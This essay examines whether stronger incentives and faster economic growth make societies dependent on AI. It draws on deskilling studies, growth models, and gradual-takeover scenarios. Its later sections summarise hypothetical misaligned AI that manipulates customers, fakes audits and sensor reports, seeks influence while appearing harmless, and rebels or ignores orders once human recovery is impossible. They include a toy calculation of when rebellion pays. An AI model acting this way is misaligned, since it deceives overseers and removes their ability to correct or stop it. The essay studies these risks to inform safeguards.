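A later study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

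| Share of examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the before-and-after changes was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skills may have suffered only while they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once AI is gone. If so, a hospital that lost its AI would soon recover, and T in the formula would be short.

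The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such losses are. The doctors in both studies kept doing examinations themselves, so neither study can show what would happen to a hospital that had left the work to machines for ten years.

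### Junior posts that no longer train experts

A profession can lose its expertise even if no individual gets worse. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff learn from routine work what can go wrong, and from the experts beside them which details they can ignore. Some of them later become the experts who check other people's work. If AI does the routine work more cheaply, firms stop giving it to juniors, and nobody is ready when the experts retire. In the paper's model, the stock of expertise, S, changes each year by

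δ × E^γ × (M + σ × V)^(1−γ) − d × S,

where E is time spent in education, M is time spent on routine work, and V is time spent practicing in simulations. The fidelity of the simulations, σ, runs from 0 to 1. The share of expertise that disappears each year is d, γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice, and δ sets the overall speed of learning. Because the formula multiplies education by practice, education produces no expertise at all without some practice.

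Suppose γ is 0.3, 5% of expertise disappears each year, and juniors do 90% less routine work. With these made-up values, expertise eventually falls to 20% of its old level, but 69% remains after ten years. A firm might therefore notice little for a decade and then need many years to train new experts. If juniors spend all the saved time in simulations that teach half as much as real work, expertise settles at 66% of its old level.

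Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct an AI system's work produce the data that trains its successor to work without them. An expert who refuses to cooperate gains little, because a colleague can sell much the same knowledge. Employers then have less reason to keep experts. But the experts' recorded decisions might also help people relearn the work after a failure, a benefit the economic model leaves out.

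Catalini and colleagues model the loss of expertise but do not measure it. The evidence they cite, a decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI, concerns jobs rather than expertise. Training with AI can also help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. These trainees still performed examinations, though, whereas the Missing Junior Loop begins when juniors no longer do the work.

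### Equipment, speed and vested interests

Old equipment costs money every year even if nobody uses it. A supermarket chain can save money immediately by canceling its phone lines and throwing away its order forms, while keeping them helps only if its usual ordering system fails. Its suppliers can also remove this fallback by closing the desks that used to take phone orders, and then even well-trained managers couldn't order by phone.

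Automated systems may also handle more decisions than the remaining staff could. Suppose an insurer's AI decides ten million claims a year, and a person would need 15 minutes for each. Doing the work by hand would take 2.5 million hours a year, or about 1,500 full-time employees. If the insurer has kept only 100, they can decide about 7% of the claims, however skilled they are. Where the work requires reactions within milliseconds, hiring more people wouldn't help, and people could take over only if the whole system were slowed down.

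Finally, some people will benefit from keeping the systems on. AI suppliers earn fees, managers have built their careers on automation, and customers enjoy lower prices. A shutdown would hurt them, so they could have honest reasons to resist it. A minister might have the legal power to order a shutdown and the engineers to carry it out, but decide against it because she would lose the next election. Dependence can therefore grow as officials become less able to use their authority, even while skills and equipment remain.

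### Self-reinforcing dependence and irreversible entanglement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself and eventually becomes irreversible. Its section on "self-reinforcing dependence" describes AI that starts with emails and administrative tasks and goes on to run projects, departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. In its account, once AI sets the pace, firms need more AI to keep up, the economy becomes more complex, and people hand over more of the critical decisions.

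A faster pace could spread from firm to firm even if none of them wants a faster economy, because each has a reason to keep up with the others. For example, if a bakery's AI changes prices every few minutes, a supermarket whose staff check prices once a day will often pay too much, so it buys its own AI system. The supermarket's orders then change all day, and its trucking company needs AI to plan routes.

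"Irreversible entanglement" is the claim that people will eventually be unable to undo their dependence on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect essential infrastructure and markets to become so entwined with AI that removing it would risk collapse, and they expect people to lose the skills to take over. They compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. They also argue that governments will be unable to remove AI from their armed forces, because a force without it would be outmatched. In this account, control passes to AI through many small decisions that each look sensible, without any AI system seizing power.

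Neither argument comes with data. The claim about pace is plausible and already fits financial trading, but it shows only that one firm can't slow down alone. Firms can slow down together if somebody has the power to make them, as exchanges do when they halt trading. The argument is strongest for armed forces, because no authority can make rival states slow down.

The claim that dependence on AI is irreversible also assumes that nobody maintains a fallback. The comparison with electricity gives less support to this assumption, because societies that can't do without electricity still prepare for temporary outages. Hospitals keep generators, and grid operators plan how to restart after a blackout. These preparations are usually enough because people want to restore the grid, but they would be less useful against misaligned AI, which people might need to keep switched off. Dependence could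 also be very hard to reverse without being irreversible, since a society that survived the first months without AI could train new experts, even if that took a generation.

### What a fallback costs

The supermarket chain with trained managers could keep them in practice by switching off its software on ten days a year. Since ordering by hand costs an extra $100,000 a day, the drills would cost $1 million a year. They would save the chain $53.2 million in a 30-day failure. If such a failure has a 1% chance each year, the average saving is $532,000 a year, which is less than the drills cost, so the chain has a financial reason to drop them.

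Society might want the chain to continue the drills. Suppose that empty shelves also cost customers and suppliers $3 million a day. The drills would then save everyone combined an average of about $1.4 million a year, which is more than the drills cost. Part of the loss falls on outsiders, as it does when firms drop human reviewers. The case for a rule requiring drills is even stronger if all the chains use the same software, because customers then can't shop elsewhere when it fails.

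In a drill, the company must actually switch off the AI. The AWS customers whose emergency procedures needed AWS could have discovered this by testing them with AWS disconnected. Backup copies in a second region or with a second supplier also shorten an outage, but the company pays for them all year. They also leave the company dependent on AI, so they protect better against one system breaking than against a fault that all AI systems share.

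Working without AI to maintain skills can harm people as well as cost money. Suppose a hospital does one in five colonoscopies without AI so that its doctors stay in practice. By the Polish figures, doctors would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients per thousand. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, which would mean about 16 more patients per thousand with missed adenomas.

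Such a policy might not even work. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If they lost skill, a few weeks in a row without AI might help more than scattered days. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under different conditions in turn. Such trials could compare the two schedules.

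Catalini and colleagues hope juniors can learn from realistic simulations, which AI could make cheaper and tailor to each learner. But they acknowledge that this changes who pays for training. An apprentice earns while she learns because her routine work is valuable to her employer. Practice in a simulation produces nothing to sell, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trainee to a competitor once she is an expert.

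## Whether stronger incentives and faster growth lead to dependence

Firms often have little financial reason to maintain a fallback even at today's pace of growth. The MTAIR team did not explain why a larger incentive to remove humans and faster growth would make dependence on AI more likely still, but four premises would be enough to support their claim:

1. A larger incentive removes more people from decisions, unless law or agreement prevents it.
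2. Firms and governments do not keep the people they remove as a fallback.
3. Faster growth makes it more expensive to wait for a human decision.
4. Faster growth shrinks a fallback of fixed size relative to the rest of the economy.

All four are plausible, but each has exceptions.

### From incentives to fewer people in decisions

A firm that cares only about profit will, almost by definition, remove more people from decisions when the incentive to do so grows. Suppose an insurer's net gain from human review varies from $0 to $10 per claim, spread evenly across that range. If the incentive to drop review grows by $3 for every claim, the insurer stops reviewing 30% of them.

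Real managers also act out of habit or principle, but competition limits how long they can do so. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm that would like to keep some decisions in human hands may have to give them up because less scrupulous rivals are more efficient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Dafoe's similar argument that everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. This applies less to organizations without competitors, such as courts, which don't lose cases to faster courts by keeping human judges.

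The pressure may also be weaker now than it will be later. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chatbots and tools that write short pieces of code, produce results that a person can check in seconds. Removing the person then saves little, but it saves much more when an agent's work would take an expert a week to check.

Laws and agreements can prevent the removal of humans from decisions only where someone can detect it. Catalini and colleagues cite Mollick's work on "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide this from their managers. Performance measures rarely give these employees credit for careful checking. An employer who can't tell whether anyone checked a report can't enforce a rule requiring a check, and a regulator usually knows even less than the employer.

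### Keeping people after removing them

When a firm removes people from decisions, its reason for doing so partly determines whether they remain available. In the health insurer example, a review cost $5 in staff time and $6 in delay. To save the $5, the insurer has to dismiss its reviewers or give them other work. But it can save the $6 just by deciding claims without waiting for them. The reviewers could then check claims after the decision, which would keep them in practice and might reveal patterns of error.

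Faster growth mainly makes delay more expensive, so it gives firms a reason to stop waiting for people, but not necessarily to get rid of them. However, an insurer that no longer waits for its reviewers will soon consider whether it still needs to employ them.

Early evidence on jobs fits the premise in occupations where AI replaces people. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly did the work itself, while employment was stable or grew where AI mostly supported human judgment. Employers therefore don't seem to be keeping many young workers in reserve, though the study covers too short a period to tell whether there will be too few experts in 2040.

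People sometimes find other ways to learn. Catalini and colleagues also cite Beane's research on robotic surgery, where trainee surgeons who got too little practice turned to "shadow learning", outside the normal channels, to acquire essential skills. This may preserve some expertise, but society can't count on it.

A fallback also doesn't have to consist of people. A supermarket whose AI fails could use a simple program that repeats last week's order. The store would have too much of some goods and too little of others, but customers could still buy food. Catalini and colleagues recommend something similar within AI systems, which they call "graceful degradation". When human oversight weakens, the system returns to a safe standard policy instead of pursuing its targets aggressively. This would help if supervision lapsed, but not if people had to switch the system off.

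### The cost of waiting

Suppose a project is worth $1 million if it starts today, and returns on investment match the growth rate of the economy. If the firm waits a time w for approval and output doubles every T, the wait costs

$1 million × (1 − 2^(−w/T)).

| Growth of output | One hour's wait | One week's wait | One year's wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a year | $3 | $570 | $29,000 |
| 30% a year | $30 | $5,000 | $231,000 |
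| Doubling every month | $950 | $148,000 | Nearly $1 million |

If output doubled every month, a week of deliberation would cost about a seventh of the project's value, but a careful one-hour review would cost less than a tenth of a percent. Faster growth therefore threatens slow procedures, such as planning permission or a long clinical trial, much more than quick ones. These figures apply only if the whole project stops during the review. If engineers can prepare the site while officials read the application, the wait costs less.

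A modest speed-up in growth could lead the health insurer to drop its reviewers, even if it bore the whole loss from its errors. Suppose the $6 cost of delay consists entirely of forgone returns and nothing else changes. Review prevents $20 of losses per decision, so it stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than $15, which happens when growth reaches about 7.7% a year.

But mistakes also cause delays. Suppose half of the $20 comes from delays, for example because a patient whose claim the insurer wrongly refused can't return to work until an appeal succeeds. If output grows by 30% a year, the review costs $58, but the errors it prevents would cost $99, so the insurer keeps its reviewers. Faster growth strengthens the incentive to remove people only where waiting for them costs more than the delays they prevent. That is probably common for routine approvals, but less common for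 decisions that could shut down a factory for a month.

### A fallback that stands still

Suppose that people run half the economy, AI runs the other half, and the human-run part stays the same size. After five years, the human-run part makes up 46% of the total if the AI-run part grows by 3% a year, 21% if it grows by 30% a year, and 3% if it doubles every year. If the AI systems then failed, society would lose just over half of its output in the slowest case and 97% in the fastest.

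*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, labor's share of GDP approaches zero as computing resources grow.

Skills may also go out of date faster. If technology changes in step with output and the economy grows ten times faster, an engineer who returns to a power company after two years will find equipment that has changed as much as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

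However, the shrinking percentage makes the fallback look weaker than it is. A human-run part that falls from 50% of the economy to 3% without getting smaller still produces as much food, electricity and medicine as before. People could live on it, though much less comfortably, if it includes the farms and power stations, but not if it is mostly theaters and restaurants. What the human-run part produces therefore matters more than its share of output, and a government can influence what it produces without making it grow as fast as the AI-run part.

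A richer society could also afford a better fallback. Suppose that keeping enough people and equipment to meet basic needs without AI costs 10% of output today. If output grows 32-fold and the cost stays the same, the fallback would take only 0.3% of output. But the people may become more expensive. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that if AI can do only some of the essential tasks, people move to the remaining ones, where their work is scarce and highly paid. Labor then keeps a substantial share of income, so a fallback made up of people could still cost around 10% of output.

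In Restrepo's model, by contrast, labor's share of income approaches zero, so even a large human reserve would eventually cost a tiny fraction of output. The reserve would be cheapest relative to income in an economy where AI does everything, which is also where society would need it most. This is a serious objection to the idea that growth must lead to dependence. Fast-growing societies could avoid dependence, but they might not, because someone still has to pay for a reserve that seems useless in most years.

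The five-year figures also assume that AI advances without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual human disempowerment for making the same assumption. A serious accident or a chip shortage could halt growth for several years and give people time to rebuild what they had let go. But an interruption can also hurt a society that has no fallback, so whether it helps depends on how dependent the society already is.

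### How slow human decisions limit growth

Keeping people in decisions can in turn limit how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose a company takes 100 days to plan, make and sell a product, and its managers spend five of those days on decisions. If AI makes everything else 100 times faster, the cycle still takes about six days, which is about 17 times faster than before. Even if everything else took no time, the cycle would take five days. If each cycle adds the same percentage to output, growth can't speed up more than twentyfold while managers still spend five days on decisions.

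In computer science, Amdahl's law is the principle that the part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI, where the unfamiliar part of a task is the slow step.

The calculation also shows how growth increases the incentive to remove people. At the start, letting AI make the managers' decisions instantly would shorten the cycle from 100 days to 95, which may not be worth the risk. Once everything else is 1,000 times faster, the same change would shorten the cycle from 5.1 days to 0.1, making it about 50 times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar idea in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They find it hard to construct a scenario with full automation but no explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

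The limit is less strict than it looks, because a manager who takes five days to approve one shop might take five days to approve a hundred. A firm could then do a bigger job in the same time, rather than the same job faster, and output per cycle could rise without more cycles per year. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites this idea, known as Gustafson's law, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Better tools might also help people decide faster. If AI summaries cut the managers' five days to half a day, the limit would rise from twentyfold to 200-fold without removing anyone.

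Research has a similar limit. Tadepalli calculates how much research an economy could do if computing power were unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks:

R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is the human work available, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, as in the weak-link formula. If AI does 95% of tasks and σ is close to zero, research capacity can rise at most twentyfold, the same as in the production example. If σ is 1/2, it can rise 400-fold.

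### Growiec and Prettner's argument

Growiec and Prettner turn the idea into a claim about control. They divide the economy into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, the information that directs those actions. Human thought counts as software. Output requires both, so even unlimited hardware is of little use without enough software.

If some of the thinking has to come from people, the supply of instructions depends on

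A × h × N,

where A is the level of technology, h is average skill and N is the size of the population. Growth then continues to rely on technology that makes people's scarce work more productive. If machines can do all the thinking, this limit disappears, and growth can reach the 20–30% a year that Growiec and Prettner expect.

Automation can extend to control because high-level decisions, such as which factories to build and which laws to pass, are also part of production. If people make these decisions, they limit everything that depends on them, however good the machines are. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a technological singularity, which they define as growth at least about ten times as fast as today, requires an AI takeover. Fully automating either production or research would be enough to trigger it.

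In their decision tree, the takeover comes first and explosive growth follows. If AI can do everything but people keep the important decisions, growth rises without exploding. They doubt that this could last, because people would still be tempted to exploit the unused opportunity. A law that keeps people in charge could therefore hold growth down while the incentive to break it gets stronger.

The argument is convincing as a reason why requiring human approval for every step would slow the economy, but less convincing as proof that fast growth requires a takeover. Growiec and Prettner define a takeover as AI making the most relevant decisions without humans being able to interfere. But humans could keep the ability to interfere without slowing growth. For example, a government could let AI plan chip production and keep a working off switch, which would slow growth only when someone used it.

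Their own growth estimate, six to nine times today's rate, also leaves some room for human decisions. In the 100-day example, the managers could keep all five of their days if the rest of the cycle became about eight to sixteen times faster. Hanson's higher forecasts leave much less room. A 50-fold speed-up would cut the whole cycle to two days, and a 600-fold speed-up would cut it to four hours.

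Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks, which suggests that people might also keep some decisions during explosive growth. In the 100-day example, each halving of the time people need doubles the limit. People would then make decisions at every date, but fewer and fewer per dollar of output.

Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking is the ultimate weak link, so even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% would prevent a singularity. If firms skip the checks, measured output can still explode, but part of it is worthless because it meets targets without giving people what they wanted. They call this a "Hollow Economy". GDP would then exaggerate both the speed-up and the loss from switching the AI off.

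### Why the two inputs are not separate

Faster growth can increase the incentive to remove people from decisions, and removing them allows faster growth. The MTAIR model leaves this connection out. The growth calculation in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* doesn't depend on whether people still approve decisions, so a user could combine a 280-fold speed-up with managers who take a week to approve each investment.

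Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose the chance of dependence is 80% if people are out of most decisions and growth speeds up greatly, 30% if only one of these happens, and 10% if neither does. Suppose also that each of the two has a 50% chance of happening. In the linked case, growth has an 80% chance of speeding up greatly if people are out of most decisions, but only a 20% chance if they aren't.

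| Chance of dependence | Inputs separate | Inputs linked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No law | 37.5% | 42% |
| A law keeps people in decisions | 20% | 14% |

Treating the inputs as separate makes dependence look slightly less likely than it is, because the two conditions occur together more often than they would if the inputs were separate. The error is larger for the law's effect. The law reduces the chance of dependence by 28 percentage points if the inputs are linked, but by only 17.5 points if they are separate. A government that relied on the separate model would therefore underestimate how much the law reduces dependence, and would also overlook that the law cuts the chance of a large speed-up from 50% to 20%.

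If output started to double every few months, people would probably already be out of most decisions, which would be part of the reason dependence was likely. Fast growth could then be a good warning sign of dependence, even if slowing growth would do little to prevent it.

The 2021 claim also covers only the incentive to remove people from decisions, not whether they are removed. If a law keeps people in place, the incentive can be large while growth is slow and society can still manage without AI. A better model would represent actual removal separately and repeat the steps each year, so that removing people this year could raise growth next year and the incentive the year after.

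Detailed growth models have a similar gap. In GATE, Epoch AI represents the need for human work alongside AI with a single number that stays constant over time. GATE does not include rules that restrict automating particular occupations, though Epoch AI hopes to add them.

### Dependence at ordinary growth rates

Societies came to depend on electricity while their economies grew at ordinary rates, so dependence doesn't require fast growth. The 2021 claim is only that faster growth makes dependence more likely, which is compatible with this example. But if dependence on AI is likely even at ordinary growth rates, the growth half of the claim matters little. For example, if AI had a 90% chance of becoming indispensable at 3% growth, explosive growth could raise that chance by at most ten percentage points.

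Dependence on AI can come before fast growth because of weak links. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, but that damage to a single link can greatly reduce output. In the earlier supermarket example, with 100 units each of ordering and shelf stocking, output was 50, and unlimited ordering could at most double it. If ordering falls to 10 units, output falls to about 9. A chain that hands its ordering to AI can therefore grow little and still lose most of its output if the AI fails.

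Jones's argument supports the claim that stronger incentives lead to dependence more than the claim that faster growth does. Firms can hand essential tasks to AI one at a time, for small savings, and the country's growth rate may hardly change. The growth rate may have more effect on how much time people have to notice their dependence and build a fallback. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and training an engineer to run a power grid by hand could take longer than that.

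### Change that is too fast for dependence

At the other extreme, growth could be too fast for dependence to develop. In the earlier example, a profession whose juniors did 90% less routine work still had 69% of its expertise after ten years. If output doubled every month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in one year, and almost everyone who knew how to run a hospital or a bank without AI would still remember how. If an AI system seized power within that year, society would lose control while it still had those skills. The chance of dependence might therefore rise with the speed of growth up to a point and then fall.

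The objection is correct but weakens the claim less than it might seem, because the very fast scenarios that end in one project taking over mostly belong to the MTAIR model's separate branch for decisive strategic advantage. An economy could also take decades to reach a high final speed-up factor, which would leave plenty of time for skills to disappear first. AI could also become indispensable in some industries well before HLMI exists.

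### A separate AI economy

Growth could also take place in an economy that people hardly use. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which advanced AI systems control their own income and respect human property rights. Human managers might give the systems this control to gain market share, or the systems might take it. The systems could act as legal persons, through human front men, or illegally. Both people and AI systems would accumulate machines, but the AI-owned part of the economy would grow so much faster that the human share would approach zero.

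World output might then grow at an enormous rate while the human part stayed relatively stagnant. If people lived entirely on what they produced themselves, growing their own food and running their own power stations, they would not depend on the AI economy at all. The earlier calculation, in which the human-run part shrinks to 3% of the total, could describe either this case or one of extreme dependence, in which people live on what AI produces.

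Complete separation seems unlikely, however. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that markets in which AI agents trade with one another can't have value if they are fully sealed off from the human economy. It uses "permeability" to mean how much events in one economy affect the other. People would want the AI economy's medicines and computers, and each purchase could replace a human supplier. The paper also warns that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them in real time and need to set limits in advance.

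Growiec and colleagues expect that the two economies might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, after which sufficiently capable AI could disregard human property rights and take over all machines and equipment. The dual economy is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that fast growth leads to dependence, but it doesn't show that people would keep control. People who don't depend on the AI systems could accept the loss from switching them off, but they may have no way to do so, because the systems would operate without them.

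### Agreements against strong incentives

The first premise makes an exception for laws and agreements, and opinions differ on how often these will hold. Growiec and Prettner see no credible way to coordinate in the AI race and expect a solution within one country to fail if others do not cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the great powers would voluntarily halt AI development at a danger threshold. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and no country could verify that the others had stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) tells a story in which countries agree to limit automation, but the agreements fail because any country that cheats captures the world market. The story illustrates the incentive to cheat but is not evidence of how governments would act.

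Faster growth makes it more tempting to break an agreement that limits growth. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and one keeps an agreement that holds its growth to 3% a year while the other breaks it. If the second country's economy grows by 30% a year, it will be 3.2 times as large as the first after five years. If it doubles every year, it will be almost 28 times as large. An agreement that survives at ordinary growth rates might collapse once AI can greatly speed up growth.

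Rivals have nevertheless accepted limits on technologies they wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses because they threatened the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. An agreement to keep humans making decisions would be harder to verify, because satellites could see missile sites, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a person or an AI approved a company's investments.

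Rules about fallbacks may be easier to keep than rules about who makes decisions. Many essential services, such as power and water, face little foreign competition. If a country requires its grid operators to maintain manual controls and practice using them, electricity will cost somewhat more, but the operators won't lose customers to foreign grids that skip the drills. The country could do this while AI makes nearly all the daily decisions, so even a very strong incentive to remove people from decisions need not leave a society unable to manage without AI. Armed forces are the hardest exception, because a rival could exploit a military's weakness while its AI was switched off, even for practice.

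## Scenarios in which people hand over control over years

Stories of AI takeover differ in how much time people have to change course. In the fast ones, a misaligned system improves so quickly that nobody can stop it once it is running. In the slow ones, misaligned systems run factories, police forces and investment funds for years while people notice problems and try to fix them. Clarke and Martin pointed out in 2021 that the slow stories therefore need an explanation for why so many people keep deploying dangerous systems for so long. In these stories, people lose control because they have strong incentives to keep deploying the systems, rather than because of a sudden gain in capability as in the fast stories.

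If, as an illustration, governments had a 20% chance each year of halting dangerous AI, a takeover that needs one year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a halt, but one that needs ten years would have only an 11% chance. For the ten-year takeover to have an 80% chance, the incentives to hand over control would have to keep the yearly chance of a halt to about 2%.

Scenarios of gradual handover assume less capable AI than scenarios of sudden takeover, because dependence on AI lowers the level of capability at which a takeover becomes possible. A system that already runs power stations and drone factories starts from a stronger position than one that must outwit or overpower everyone from nothing, and it doesn't need to seize anything if people hand over every important decision.

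"Slow" describes how AI capabilities advance, in steps instead of a leap. It implies little about the economy, which may be booming.

In a 2021 survey, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people working on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligent system and 34% to two slow scenarios that Paul Christiano had described in 2019. They assigned most of the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

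### Goals that are easy to measure

Both of those scenarios, which the MTAIR team adopted as their outcomes with misaligned AI, come from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay is about the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But trial and error can't settle whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because that requires understanding what makes a society good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between people's ability to pursue easily measured goals and their ability to pursue the goals they actually have.

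In the story, companies first profit by serving customers, and later by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, but eventually their advisers only make them believe they are having an effect.

Almost anyone with a target to meet gains from removing people from decisions. If the target is quarterly profit, an AI system that tries thousands of strategies will beat a manager who thinks about what customers need. The essay gives no growth rate, but it predicts that people "really will be getting richer for a while" and that any country that slows down will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. The growth figures also become harder to trust, because looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the systems pursue.

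People become dependent on AI as they automate the work of fixing the problems it causes. For a while, they notice abuses, improve the measures and ban the worst practices themselves. As the economy becomes more complex, this work also becomes too hard for them, so they hand it to automated systems that pursue some measurable goal of their own. By then, hardly anyone can tell whether a shutdown would do more good than harm. A country in this position might still have the working equipment and legal authority for a shutdown, but it would lack the judgment to use them. Christiano doesn't expect this to happen on a clear date, and thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

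### A boom that nobody understands

In 2021, Christiano wrote a more detailed story in which alignment is harder, and society copes better, than he expects. Automated factories, warehouses and power plants spring up everywhere, and investors fear missing out. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment plan on its merits, so they judge the AI systems by their results.

Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a pyramid scheme. A factory conspires with its auditors to report sales that never took place. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure the messages coming out of it still sound cheerful. People fix each of these problems by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalizing systems for frauds that are discovered later. Life gets better by every measure people have.

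Investors, customers and defense contractors all gain from the boom. Human chief executives stay in office, but they mainly decide what to delegate, and their AI assistants tell them what to say about it. The US government's top priority is to keep pace with China, because it fears that falling even a few years behind would make the US irrelevant.

Two kinds of dependence on AI develop at different times. Early on, people could still shut everything down and let the factories stand idle while experts work out what is going on. But no country can do so alone without accepting military defeat, so military competition, rather than a lack of skills, rules out a shutdown. Later, anonymous drones become able to rob and kidnap people, and every city needs automated defenses that nobody understands. From then on, switching off the AI would be dangerous even if every rival did the same.

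Christiano gives no growth rate for this story, but he describes change that accelerates noticeably every month. He thinks going from a somewhat strange world to a technological singularity would take roughly 3 to 30 years, and he sets the story near the 3-year end. He thinks a slower version would be much less frightening because people would have longer to solve the problems. This supports the growth half of the 2021 claim, although it concerns the speed of change rather than the economy's eventual growth rate.

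In the end, the machines take over the sensors and replace the data with reports that everything is going perfectly, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts aren't surprised, because they had known for some time that they could check one machine's report only by asking another machine.

### Companies that prefer to deal with machines

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, though no single person or machine is to blame. The slow one is the "Production Web". As Clarke and Martin summarize it, companies build AI agents to fill particular gaps in the market, and the agents link up into a web that nobody planned. The agents pursue a crude goal such as maximum output, without even trying to win people's approval.

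*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2023 passage by Critch and Russell on the forces behind such a web. Companies automate their own work to operate faster, and they prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Each company's incentive to remove people therefore grows as more companies do so.

Suppose a wholesaler would lose $2 per deal by replacing its human buyers with AI, because the errors would cost more than the wages it saves. But it would also gain $10 on every deal with an automated partner, money that would otherwise go to a faster firm. The wholesaler earns more by keeping its human buyers while fewer than 20% of its partners are automated, and by replacing them once the share is higher. If all firms are in the same position, a few reckless ones can push the share past 20%, and then every other firm has a reason to follow. A rule that protects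 human decisions would therefore be much easier to introduce before that point than after it.

Clarke and Martin describe a process that lasts several years and give no growth rate. In their scenario, nobody stops it even as humanity visibly loses control, because shareholders and customers benefit throughout and companies gain influence over their regulators.

The decisive change in this story is that the machines stop depending on people. Once automated companies can buy everything they need from one another, they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. They eventually use up resources such as drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't. People's dependence on AI helps explain why they wait too long to act, but even a society that had kept all its skills might be unable to stop the companies.

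In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to its extinction, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. This is in addition to other risks from AI, and he expected most of it to fall between 2030 and 2040. The figure is one researcher's personal estimate.

### Systems that wait until recovery is impossible

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence. Training favors whichever version of a system scores best, and an influence-seeking system will score well because it needs good scores to be put into use. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals, and few of those goals are what developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before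 it is clever enough to fake them. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

At first, these systems earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. People who try to weed them out by promoting systems that seem nice only train them to seem nice. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears.

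In this scenario, the catastrophe is triggered once society depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A system that rebels before then risks losing everything when people regain control, but after that point it has more to gain by securing influence over whatever comes next.

Being able to manage without AI could deter AI systems from rebelling. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system can expect 1 unit of influence if it keeps behaving well. Rebelling would get it 10 units if society can't recover and nothing if society can. The system then expects more influence from rebelling if society has less than a 90% chance of recovering. A country that raises this chance from 85% to 95% by practicing how to operate without AI could prevent the rebellion, even if it never needs this fallback. This works only if the systems know about the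 fallback and can't sabotage it beforehand.

The catastrophe would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail under the strain and cause others to fail, and frightened people would make things worse. In a quieter version, with no disaster, a general gives an order and the automated army ignores it. When the government tries to respond, its other institutions ignore its orders too.

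The essay again gives no growth rate, but Christiano expects both parts of his story to be worse if progress is fast. He also expects faster progress to make broad deployment of AI less likely. In the extreme case, the same problems would arise within a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. This fits the earlier objection that growth could be too fast for dependence to develop.

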